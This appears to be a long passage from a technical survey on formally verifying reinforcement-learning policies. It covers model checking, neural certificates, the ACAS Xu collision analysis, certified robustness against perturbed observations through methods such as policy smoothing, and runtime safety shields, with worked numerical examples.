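where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.

For example, a delivery robot might have three states: on the road, delivered and crashed. On the road, it can drive fast or slowly, and its policy picks each speed half the time.

| | Delivers | Crashes | Stays on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
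| Policy (average) | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Let p be the probability that the robot eventually crashes. It can crash on this step, or stay on the road and face the same risk again, so p = 0.01 + 0.59p. This gives p = 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%. With more states, each state has its own equation, and the model checker solves them together. If an attacker can choose the speed, the checker uses the worst action in each state instead of the average. Here the worst action is always to drive fast, which gives p = 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%.

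For a limited number of steps, the checker starts from zero and applies the equation repeatedly, which gives 1% for one step, 1.6% for two and 1.9% for three. Value iteration approximates the unlimited case in the same way and stops when the result barely changes. This stopping rule can give a badly wrong result. Suppose that at each step the robot crashes with probability 0.0000005, delivers with the same probability, and otherwise stays on the road. Its chance of eventually crashing is 50%, but a program that stops when the change is below one in a million will finish after one iteration and report a risk of almost zero.

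In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) applied model checking to an agent that crosses a 6-by-6 grid while a learning opponent tries to collide with it. After 2,000 training episodes, they built a Markov chain from the agent's learned action values and used the PRISM model checker to compute the probability that the agent reaches its goal within 100 steps.

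The states of their chain are the agent's own locations, at most 36 of them. This keeps the chain small but leaves out the opponent's location, which also affects the risk of a collision. Including it raises the maximum to 36² = 1,296 states, and with three opponents the maximum is 36⁴, or about 1.7 million. This growth is called state explosion. A robot described by six numbers, each rounded to 100 levels, has a trillion states. An LTL formula can enlarge the model further because the checker combines the chain with an automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula. Marzari and colleagues note that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

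### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and meets certain conditions. Each condition concerns at most one step, so checking them does not require following runs. Anyone can check the conditions without knowing how the function was found. Three kinds of certificate are common for policies.

| Certificate | Conditions | What follows |
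|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 at every starting state and B > 0 at every bad state. From any state with B ≤ 0, the next state also has B ≤ 0. | The system never reaches a bad state. |
| Lyapunov function V | V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. At every other state, V falls with each step. | The system settles at the target. |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale V | V is never negative. V ≤ 1 at every starting state and V ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every bad state. At every state outside the target with V < 1/(1 − ρ), the expected next value is at least ε below the current one, for some fixed ε > 0. | The system reaches the target without visiting a bad state, with probability at least ρ. |

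A barrier function is an inductive invariant written as a formula. For the corridor robot with sensor errors of up to 0.4 m, B(d) = 1 − d works. Engineers also use barrier functions at run time to filter out unsafe actions.

For the drone, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies x by 0.8 and so reduces V by 36%. In general, proving convergence to the target also requires that V and the dynamics are continuous and that the states stay in a bounded region. A Lyapunov function alone does not guarantee that the system avoids bad states on its way to the target.

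The supermartingale condition is like a casino where every bet loses money on average. A gambler who enters with 1 euro and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever holding 40 euros, because a higher chance would mean that the expected holdings had risen. For the delivery robot, let V be 1 on the road, 0 after a delivery and 40 after a crash. From the road, the expected next value is 0.59 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.99, which is below the current value of 1. The chance of a crash is therefore at most 1/40, or 2.5%, and the exact value was 2.4%. Because V falls on average while the robot is on the road but can't go below zero, the robot eventually leaves the road with probability 1.

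### Training a certificate and repairing it

For a neural-network policy in a continuous environment, people can rarely write down a certificate by hand. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, which they presented at the CAV verification conference in 2025, train a second neural network to be the supermartingale. The procedure is a loop between a learner and a verifier:

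1. Train a policy with any common reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Train the certificate network to meet the conditions at sampled states.
3. Divide the state space into small cells and check the conditions in each one.
4. If a cell fails, check whether smaller cells could solve the problem. If so, divide that cell further.
5. If violations remain, add them to the training data, adjust both networks and return to step 3.

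The final proof covers the adjusted policy, which may differ from the original. A poorly trained certificate can't cause a false proof, because the verifier checks every condition.

To cover a whole cell, the verifier computes the expected next value at the centre and adds a safety margin. The margin is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the cell, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If the constant is 10 and every state in the cell is within 0.01 of the centre, the margin is 0.1. A steep certificate therefore needs very small cells, and the number of cells grows quickly as they shrink.

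High probabilities require steep certificates. To prove ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the bad ones. If these states are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The condition on each step becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(current state) − ε.

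This condition is harder for a given function to satisfy than the ordinary one, but the smaller rise matters more in practice. Together with a better method for bounding Lipschitz constants, the smaller rise allowed proofs for probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The logarithm doesn't weaken the guarantee, because exp(V) is an ordinary supermartingale.

The method assumes a policy without memory that has access to the true state, and it requires the exact dynamics and noise distribution. The 99.9999% figure is therefore a probability within the model and doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

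Marzari and colleagues observe that a learned certificate moves the verification problem without removing it, since somebody now has to verify the certificate network.

### Collisions in the early ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows that proofs about single decisions can fall far short of proving safety. Its designers first computed a table of over 2 GB that maps each situation to one of five advisories: weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, strong right turn, or "clear of conflict". Researchers then compressed the table into 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 MB.

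*Reluplex* (2017) tested ten properties of these networks. One proof, which took almost eight hours of computation, showed that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. But this property only requires them to advise a turn, which could be in the wrong direction. Another property failed in 35 networks, where "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advisory under conditions in which it never should have been. The researchers later judged this acceptable.

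*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether the aircraft avoid collisions. Its assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The analysis checks for collisions once a second.

The method works backwards from collisions. It divides all collision states into about 1.3 million groups and computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier for each possible turn. It keeps only the positions at which a network would have advised that turn. It repeats this one second further back each time until no positions are left or the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. If a path reaches that distance, the system can reach a collision from a normal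 start.

Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. Each group of states then produces a limited number of possible inputs, so the verifier can run the networks, whatever their size or architecture, on all of them. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so an operator who wants the guarantee would have to deploy the rounding too. A counterexample also applies to the original networks if replaying it on them still leads to a collision.

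The method usually found such collisions in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs for a network.

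Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. They also found that aircraft could collide under the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Random simulation would probably have missed that case. In 150 million simulations of encounters where the two aircraft start at different heights, Bak and Tran found about seven collisions, none with the protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. They also point out that the usual measure for such systems, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, can look good even if the system causes some collisions.

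The collisions are stronger evidence against the system because they occur even with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. The same favourable assumptions weaken the safety proof, which doesn't cover a pilot who reacts late or an intruder that turns.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how long the guarantee must last and what is known about the environment.

| Method | Horizon | Size of the problem | Model required |
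|---|---|---|---|
| Proven envelope and network verifier | Unlimited | Networks of up to 270 ReLUs in the 2024 study | Equations of motion and a safety proof for the envelope |
| Reachability analysis | Up to 40 s in ARCH-COMP 2026 | Up to 12 state variables | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances |
| Probabilistic model checking | Limited or unlimited | Finitely many states, whose number multiplies with each variable | All transition probabilities |
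| Learned supermartingale | Unlimited | Few state variables, because the number of cells multiplies with each one | Equations of motion and the distribution of the noise |

Sometimes no available tool can verify the ideal property. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) concerns drones that may stay in the air for any length of time, so the ideal property has no time limit. The reachability tool CORA could not handle unlimited time, and the network verifier Marabou could not handle differential equations. The researchers had to replace the property with two simpler ones, one that left out the full dynamics and one that had a time limit.

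Researchers can also replace a continuous system with a finite one that includes all its possible behaviour. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that such discrete abstractions allow proofs about infinite runs. However, they can cause false alarms, since the finite system may do things that the real one can't.

### Memory and several agents

If a policy has memory, the state of the whole system has to include it. ACAS Xu's only memory is its previous advisory, so Bak and Tran could try all five possible advisories at each backward step. A recurrent neural network might carry 64 numbers from one step to the next. Halving the range of each number once would divide the memory space into 2⁶⁴ pieces, or about 18 billion billion. Reachability analysis can in principle identify which memory states occur, but only if the enclosures stay small enough to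 be useful.

Other agents also enlarge the state, and someone has to specify what they may do. In the ACAS Xu study, the intruder has no choices. If it could turn freely and fly faster than the protected aircraft, no policy could guarantee safety, so a useful proof needs some limit on its behaviour. One option is to assume that the other agent follows a fixed policy, which makes it part of the environment. But if that agent keeps learning, its next update changes the environment and the proof no longer applies.

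## Certifying performance when observations are attacked

A closed-loop proof can cover false sensor readings if there is an explicit model of how the environment responds to each action, but no such model exists for a video game or a busy road. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that need only the policy and a way to run it. These guarantees bound how much reward an attacker can take away by altering what the agent sees.

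### The state-adversarial MDP

The usual model for this problem is the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It extends an ordinary MDP by giving each state s a set B(s) of states that the attacker may report in its place. In the experiments, B(s) contains every state whose coordinates each differ from those of s by at most ε. The agent chooses its action based on the false state ŝ, but the environment continues from the true state s, so the attacker can do harm only by causing the agent to choose worse actions.

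In a small environment, the damage to a fixed policy π is easy to compute. Its value under the strongest attack satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ṽ(s′)],

where the last sum runs over the next states s′. Applying this equation repeatedly converges to the correct values. Zhang and colleagues assume that the false report depends only on the current state. This costs little if the policy has no memory, because the attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, in which a rule without memory is good enough.

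Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between doors A and B, a sensor reports which one is correct, and an attacker can reverse the report. A robot that follows the report picks the wrong door whenever the attacker reverses it. One that always picks A succeeds only when A is correct. One that tosses a coin succeeds half the time, whichever door is correct.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some SA-MDPs have a randomized policy for which no deterministic policy does at least as well in every state, which can't happen in an ordinary MDP. They also prove that an SA-MDP may have no best memoryless policy. In the two-door example, a policy's success rates when A is correct and when B is correct can add up to at most 1, so once they reach that limit, raising one lowers the other.

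Memory helps if a wrong door delays the robot by only one step. A robot that remembers its failure tries the other door next and delivers by the second attempt. Without memory, a robot that trusts the sensor keeps returning to the wrong door as long as the attacker keeps lying, and one that tosses a coin needs two attempts on average.

### Certifying one action at a time

CARRL (Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning), a method by Lütjens, Everett and How, is for agents that learn Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) summarise it in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. For each action, the agent uses interval and linear bounds on the network to compute a lower bound on the Q-value over every possible true state within ε of its observation. It then takes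 the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose the corridor robot earns one point per metre, discounted by 0.9 per step, and loses 100 points if it comes too close to the wall. With sensor errors of up to 0.6 m, a reading of 2.55 m is possible at any distance from 1.95 to 3.15 m. At 1.95 m, driving forward loses 100 points and standing still loses nothing, so the lower bounds are −100 and 0, and the robot stays. At a reading of 2.7 m, the true distance is at least 2.1 m. Driving forward is then worth at least 1 point and waiting a step at least 0.9, so the robot moves. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound prevents the collision that errors of 0.6 m can cause with the original policy.

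The example uses the true Q-values, but a real agent has only a network's estimates. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL essentially guarantees the stability of these estimates, not the reward the agent will collect. If the network has wrongly learned that driving forward at 1.95 m is harmless, the lower bound will be wrong too. Even a correct Q-value normally leaves out attacks at later steps, because it is calculated as if the agent's later observations will be accurate.

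An alternative is to prove at each step that no permitted false observation would change the agent's action. If every proof succeeds, the attack has no effect on the run, but if even one fails, there is no useful bound on the total reward. This is a strict requirement for a game like Pong, where a wrong move while the ball is flying away may do no harm.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues certify the outcome of the whole episode while allowing individual actions to change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The agent draws a new noise value for every number in every observation from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training includes the same noise so that the policy learns to cope with it.

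The attacker has a single budget ε for the episode. If c₁, c₂, … are the changes to individual numbers across all steps, the attack must satisfy

√(c₁² + c₂² + …) ≤ ε.

This limits the l2 norm, or ordinary length, of the whole attack. The attacker may divide the budget freely, for instance by saving it for when the ball approaches the paddle.

Suppose the smoothed policy succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks. "Success" can mean any outcome of the episode, such as a win or a total reward above some level. Under attack, the policy still succeeds with probability at least

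Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The formula comes from the worst possible environment, in which the agent succeeds exactly when the noise on the first number it sees stays below some threshold. For p = 0.95, the threshold is 1.645σ. If an attacker raises the number by ε, the noise must stay below 1.645σ − ε. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 0.645 standard deviations, and the chance of success falls to about 0.74.

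Small changes add up over many steps. An attacker who alters one number by 0.05 at each of 100 steps needs a budget of √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, for which the bound is only about 0.20. The bound drops below one half at the 44th change.

### Attackers who adapt during the episode

Smoothing was already a common defence for image classifiers, where the attacker alters one picture once. An attacker facing a reinforcement learning agent can watch how the noise has affected the agent so far in the episode and use that to choose the next change. The altered observations then don't follow a shifted normal distribution, so the proof for classifiers doesn't apply, and Kumar and colleagues had to prove the formula again for this case.

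They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. If the attacker decides by tossing coins, at least one sequence of tosses does at least as much damage as the average, and the attacker could use that sequence every time. They then show that no adaptive attacker can push the success rate lower than it would fall in the worst environment if the attacker used the whole budget on the first number of the first observation.

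This result makes intuitive sense because normal noise with the same σ in every number is symmetric in all directions, so only the total length of a shift matters. The noise at later steps is also independent of everything the attacker has seen, so knowing the past doesn't help the attacker do more with the remaining budget.

The bound already allows for the worst possible environment, so it covers adaptive attackers as well, although adapting may still help against a particular agent, as in Pong. The bound requires that the attacker choose each change without knowing the noise about to be added. The random number generator therefore has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who could predict it could cancel the noise.

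### What smoothing can certify in practice

Nobody knows p exactly, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it by running each agent for 10,000 episodes. The general inequality they use for scores puts such an estimate within about 0.014 of the truth with 95% confidence. A measured success rate of 0.95 therefore counts as only 0.936, and the bound at ε = σ drops from 0.74 to 0.70. The guarantee is worst-case over attackers but depends on a statistical estimate of p. For games with many possible scores, the method applies the formula to the probability of exceeding each score and combines the results into a bound on the average score.

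The experiments covered CartPole, a single point of Pong, the video game Freeway and a version of the hill-climbing car task. In CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agent's certified average under any attack was higher than an undefended agent's average under one actual attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the certificates were too pessimistic or because the attack was too weak.

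The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. This may be because the formula treats the whole episode as if it depended on one number. Under this assumption, an attack budget large enough to make the agent lose one point in the worst case is also large enough to make it lose the whole match, even though a real attacker would have to spread that budget over many points.

A total budget is also restrictive for images. The Atari agents see pictures of 84 by 84 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a practically invisible change of 1/255 to every pixel has a length of 84/255 ≈ 0.33 per picture. Over the roughly 100 steps of one Pong point, the combined length is 3.3. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.95, the bound is then practically zero.

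The noise can also make a safe policy unsafe. With a perfect sensor, the original corridor robot never moves from 1.95 m. With smoothing at σ = 0.2, it moves if the noise exceeds 0.55 m, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening at each step and a 26% chance of happening at least once in 100 steps. Smoothing is therefore better suited to guarantees about average performance than to requirements that must never be violated.

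### CROP, ReCePS and the choice of norm

CROP (Certifying Robust Policies), a later method by Wu and colleagues, also relies on noise. It averages the Q-values over Gaussian noise added to the observation. The averaged values can't change abruptly, so the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions gives a distance within which no false observation can change the agent's choice. CROP can also bound the total reward, either by sampling noisy runs or by searching through the action changes that an attacker could cause.

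ReCePS, by Mu and colleagues, searches for the lowest average reward among all probability distributions over runs that are close enough to the distribution without an attack. This set includes every distribution the attacker can cause and usually others, but using it makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The table follows the accounts by Li and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues.

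| Method | What it guarantees | Limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL | A lower bound on the network's Q-value for each action | A ball around each observation |
| Policy smoothing | A lower bound on the success rate or average total reward | l2 norm over the whole episode |
| CROP | An unchanged action in a given state, or a lower bound on total reward | l2 norm |
| ReCePS | A lower bound on average total reward | l2, l1 or l0 norm |

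The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all changes, and the l0 norm counts how many numbers the attacker alters. A method that supports more norms doesn't always give better bounds. Li and colleagues show that, when the attacker alters one observation within an l1 budget of ε, the probability of any outcome changes by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. For ε = σ this is about 0.38, so if the success rate is 0.95 without an attack, the guaranteed minimum under attack is 0.57. But the l2 norm of an attack is never larger than its l1 norm, so the policy-smoothing formula also applies, and it raises the guaranteed minimum to 0.74.

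### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify the quantity

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β < 0,

which for small β is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. A more negative β means greater aversion to risk. With β = −0.1, a policy that returns 0 or 22 with equal probability scores 5.9, while one that always returns 10 scores 10, although its average is lower.

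The proof assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' result supports this simplification for l1 and l2 budgets, because such an attack is the worst case. The paper also allows norms above l2, under which an attacker can achieve a larger l2 norm by spreading the changes over many steps. For the same l4 norm, a hundred equal changes at different steps have about three times the l2 norm of a single change. The simplification would therefore need a separate proof for these norms.

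Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β and compared their certified bounds. On LunarLander, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem showed the same pattern, whether or not the quantity being certified was itself risk-averse.

The maintenance problem suggests an explanation. The agent sees how worn a machine is and repairs it once the wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so a false reading is less likely to make the agent put off a necessary repair. But if the threshold is too low, the agent spends too much on unnecessary repairs.

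Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, but that confidence level doesn't account for picking the best of several agents afterwards. If an engineer certifies six agents and deploys the one with the highest bound, there is up to a 6% chance that at least one of the six bounds is too high.

### Pruning and the size of a bound

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make the network cheaper to run. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) study its effect on the reward that an observation attack can take away. Their theorem covers feedforward networks whose activation functions have limited slope, such as ReLU. The network must output either the mean of a normal distribution with fixed spread or the probabilities of a finite set of actions. The largest possible loss from any state is then at most

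αcLε.

Here ε limits the change at each step, L is a product of the sizes of the weight matrices and the slopes of the activation functions, and c depends on the type of policy. The constant α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)R, where R is the largest possible reward per step, comes from Zhang and colleagues. Setting a weight to zero can't increase L, so pruning can't increase the bound.

The title claims more than this. Suppose a network computes x − x with two neurons that cancel out. Its output is always zero, so no attack can change it. If pruning removes one neuron, the output becomes x, and any false reading changes it directly. L falls from 2 to about 1.4, so the bound improves even though the network has become less robust.

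The bound is also too large to be informative in many cases. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800R. With L = 2, ε = 0.05 and c = ¼ (the value for a finite set of actions), the bound on the loss is 495R. Returns can range from −100R to 100R, so no attack could reduce the return by more than 200R.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that further training after pruning can increase L again. On three simulated robots, they report up to 25% higher certified robustness while keeping at least 95% of the original reward, usually at moderate levels of pruning. An agent with every weight set to zero would be perfectly robust but useless, so pruning has to be limited.

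### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, which exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, often fails in its simplest form. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that earned 5,271 points on average without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. When they attacked it during half of its training steps, the two averages fell to 234 and 98.

A fixed attack strength is rarely right everywhere. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in an open field can recover from a strong attack, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible, so the agent never gets the reward it needs to learn from. A weak attack would let it cross but teach it little elsewhere. Their method adjusts the strength to the situation so that the agent can still obtain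 a chosen share of the reward at stake.

Zhang and colleagues instead penalised the agent during training whenever a small false change to its observations could alter its choice of action. The humanoid then earned 6,624 points without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, so that the agent keeps facing new attacks.

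These methods can greatly improve an agent, but the reward under the strongest known attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case reward, because someone may find a stronger attack. A certificate gives a lower limit, which can be far below the upper one. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agents kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but their verifier could not certify that any of its actions would stay unchanged.

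In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined how much an agent's apparent robustness depends on the attackers used to test it. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200 learned attackers per agent, while they used 2,328. The table shows their results for a simulated running robot. They implemented the older defences themselves.

| Training method | Reward without attack | Lowest reward under attack |
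|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changed actions (Zhang and colleagues) | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Alternating training with a learned attacker | 5,401 | 343 |
| WocaR-RL, which estimates worst-case values with an extra network | 5,666 | −89 |
| Advis, the new method | 4,781 | 4,111 |

The attack settings that worked best against one defence were often ineffective against another. A researcher who reuses settings from an earlier paper may therefore conclude that a new defence is robust when the attacks were poorly suited to it. Averages over attackers can also mislead, because an agent that resists most attacks may still fail completely against a few. Advis did best in this test, but testing against 2,328 attackers does not guarantee how it will perform against others.

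### Opponents who make only legal moves

Certificates against false observations don't cover attackers who change the real situation. Wang and Liu (2025) study one such attack in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, using the cooking game Overcooked. Before play begins, the attacker may put a few onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot. Mainstream agents earned much less reward under this attack, even though they saw the kitchen exactly as it was. Wang and Liu conclude that existing robust training methods may not suit this problem.

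The attacks on the Go program KataGo exploit the same gap. Adversarial policies, which are agents trained to beat a particular opponent, won more than 97% of games against the original program and most games against two versions trained to resist them. The adversarial policies made only legal moves, and both players saw the board correctly.

A certificate against false observations would not have revealed the program's weakness to an adversarial policy. The attacker doesn't alter any observation, so ε is zero and the smoothing formula returns p. If a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents, its certified win rate at ε = 0 is also 99%, even if it wins fewer than 3% against an adversarial policy. Both figures can be correct because the opponent is part of the environment, and p applies only to the opponents in the test games.

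Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between an SA-MDP, where the attacker changes only what the agent sees, and a two-player game, where the opponent's moves change the true state. To protect a Go program, a guarantee would have to cover every legal reply to every move the program makes. The certificate for Pong likewise covers only false observations in games against the built-in opponent, and a different opponent would require a new certificate.

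## Enforcing safety while the agent runs

A shield is a small component that sits between the policy and the environment and blocks unsafe actions. Engineers only have to prove that the shield works and can leave the policy unproved. A proof about the trained network itself has to be repeated after every retraining, and for a large network it may never succeed. Georgescu and colleagues trace the idea of shielding to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable safety controller supervises an unreliable one. Permission checks on a software agent's tools follow the same principle.

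### Computing a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield automatically from a safety property in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a model with finitely many states. It must allow everything the real environment can do, but it needs only the details that matter for safety. It leaves out the reward and the policy, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the policy network.

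A program then treats the abstraction as a game. The agent chooses actions, and the environment chooses the outcomes and tries to cause a violation. The program solves the game as follows:

1. Start with all states that satisfy the property.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a state outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more can be removed.

The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in this region.

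Alshiekh and colleagues use a car approaching a cliff to explain why the shield has to plan ahead. Suppose the car moves along a row of squares, its speed is the number of squares it covers per step, and it can change speed by at most one before each step. At the last square with speed 2, it can only brake to speed 1, so it falls. The first round removes this state. With two squares left and speed 3, it can at best brake to speed 2, which takes it to the last square at that speed, so the second round removes that state too. The shield therefore forbids accelerating with five squares left and speed 2, because the car would then have two squares left and speed 3.

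Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip, so a move may cover up to 1.2 m, while the sensor error is still at most 0.4 m. The robot can always stand still, so the winning region contains every distance of at least 1 m. At a reading of x, the true distance is at least x − 0.4 before a move and at least x − 1.6 after it. The shield therefore permits forward motion only at readings of at least 2.6 m. The trained policy moves at any reading above 2.5 m, so the shield overrules it between 2.5 and 2.6 m. The same shield would protect a policy that always selects forward motion.

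The shield uses the same sensor as the policy, so its threshold depends on the threat model. If an attacker can shift the reading by 0.6 m, the sensor can show 2.6 m when the wall is 2 m away, and the robot can end up 0.8 m from the wall. The threshold would then have to be 2.8 m.

### Before or after the policy chooses

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. The two keep the agent equally safe but affect learning differently.

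A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that its corrections can bias what the agent learns. Suppose the robot proposes to drive forward at a reading of 2.55 m and the shield makes it stand still. If the learning algorithm credits the result to "forward", the robot learns that proposing "forward" here is as good as standing still, so it has no reason to stop proposing it.

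In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a different update, which records the blocked action with a value of zero and credits the result to the action the agent carried out. They prove that the algorithm learns the best policy that uses only permitted actions, if rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a blocked action's value of zero could be higher than the value of every permitted action.

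### Limiting the probability of harm

The shields described so far block every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, this can rule out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced shields that use probabilistic model checking to measure the risk of each action in an MDP. The risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible.

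A δ-shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. With δ = 0.5, it permits any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't limit the total risk of a run.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives a small example of the problem. A robot must make three crossings. At each of the first two, it can take a fast route with a 10% chance of a crash or a slow route with none. The third has an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking both slow routes gives a total risk of 10%, and taking one fast route gives 19%, so one fast route is acceptable if the limit is 20%. But the δ-shield compares 19% with 10% at the first crossing, permits the fast route, and then makes the same comparison at the second. A robot that takes both fast routes has a 27.1% chance of crashing. Replacing the comparison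 with a fixed limit of 20% per action doesn't help, since each fast route has a risk of 19% when the shield evaluates it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the term "probabilistic shield" in a second sense, for a component that combines the policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy. This component balances safety against reward and does not enforce a fixed limit on the risk of a run.

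### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

If the permitted risk is zero, the original kind of shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield does both.

Their example uses a limit of 50%. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where it has an equal chance of being sent left or right. Each side has a pit, which the robot can drive round or into. One policy drives into the pit only on the left, and another only on the right. Each has a risk of 50%, so both are safe by this definition. A third policy drives into the pit on both sides, so it always fails.

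A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must let the first policy drive into the left pit and the second into the right one. The third policy makes the same choice as the first on the left and the same choice as the second on the right. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other side, so it must let the third policy through too. Blocking the choice on either side would mean interfering with a safe policy.

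The result depends on the shield having access only to the current run. A shield with access to the whole policy could compute the policy's total risk, but this would require verifying the policy, which was the original problem.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then construct shields that give up part of one property. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy behaves as safely as possible in all the situations that the current run has missed. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

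Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)].

V(s) is the lowest achievable risk from state s, Q(s, a) is the risk of action a in that state, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the run up to step k. The shield blocks any action that would push the total above the limit minus V at the start. In the crossing example, this allowance is 10 percentage points. The first fast route uses 9, and the second would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks the second.

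At the junction, however, the optimistic shield lets the robot drive into the pit on both sides, because on each side it assumes the robot would have been careful on the other. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can't guarantee the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the robot would not have been careful on the other side, so it doesn't let the robot drive into the pit on either side. This guarantees the limit but also blocks safe policies.

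A saturated shield is a compromise, and making it any more permissive would break the limit. Which policies it blocks is partly arbitrary. At the junction, for example, it could permit driving into the left pit and forbid driving into the right one, or the reverse. It could also permit the left pit with probability up to 0.3 and the right one with probability up to 0.7.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but have no general algorithm for computing one. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and extend it using recorded behaviour. A program adds each recorded choice only if permitting it would keep the worst-case risk within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a more useful one later.

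The extension can also happen while the agent runs, but only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, it could allow the left pit when the robot goes left and the right pit when the robot goes right. The robot would then fall in every time, even though each version of the shield was safe.

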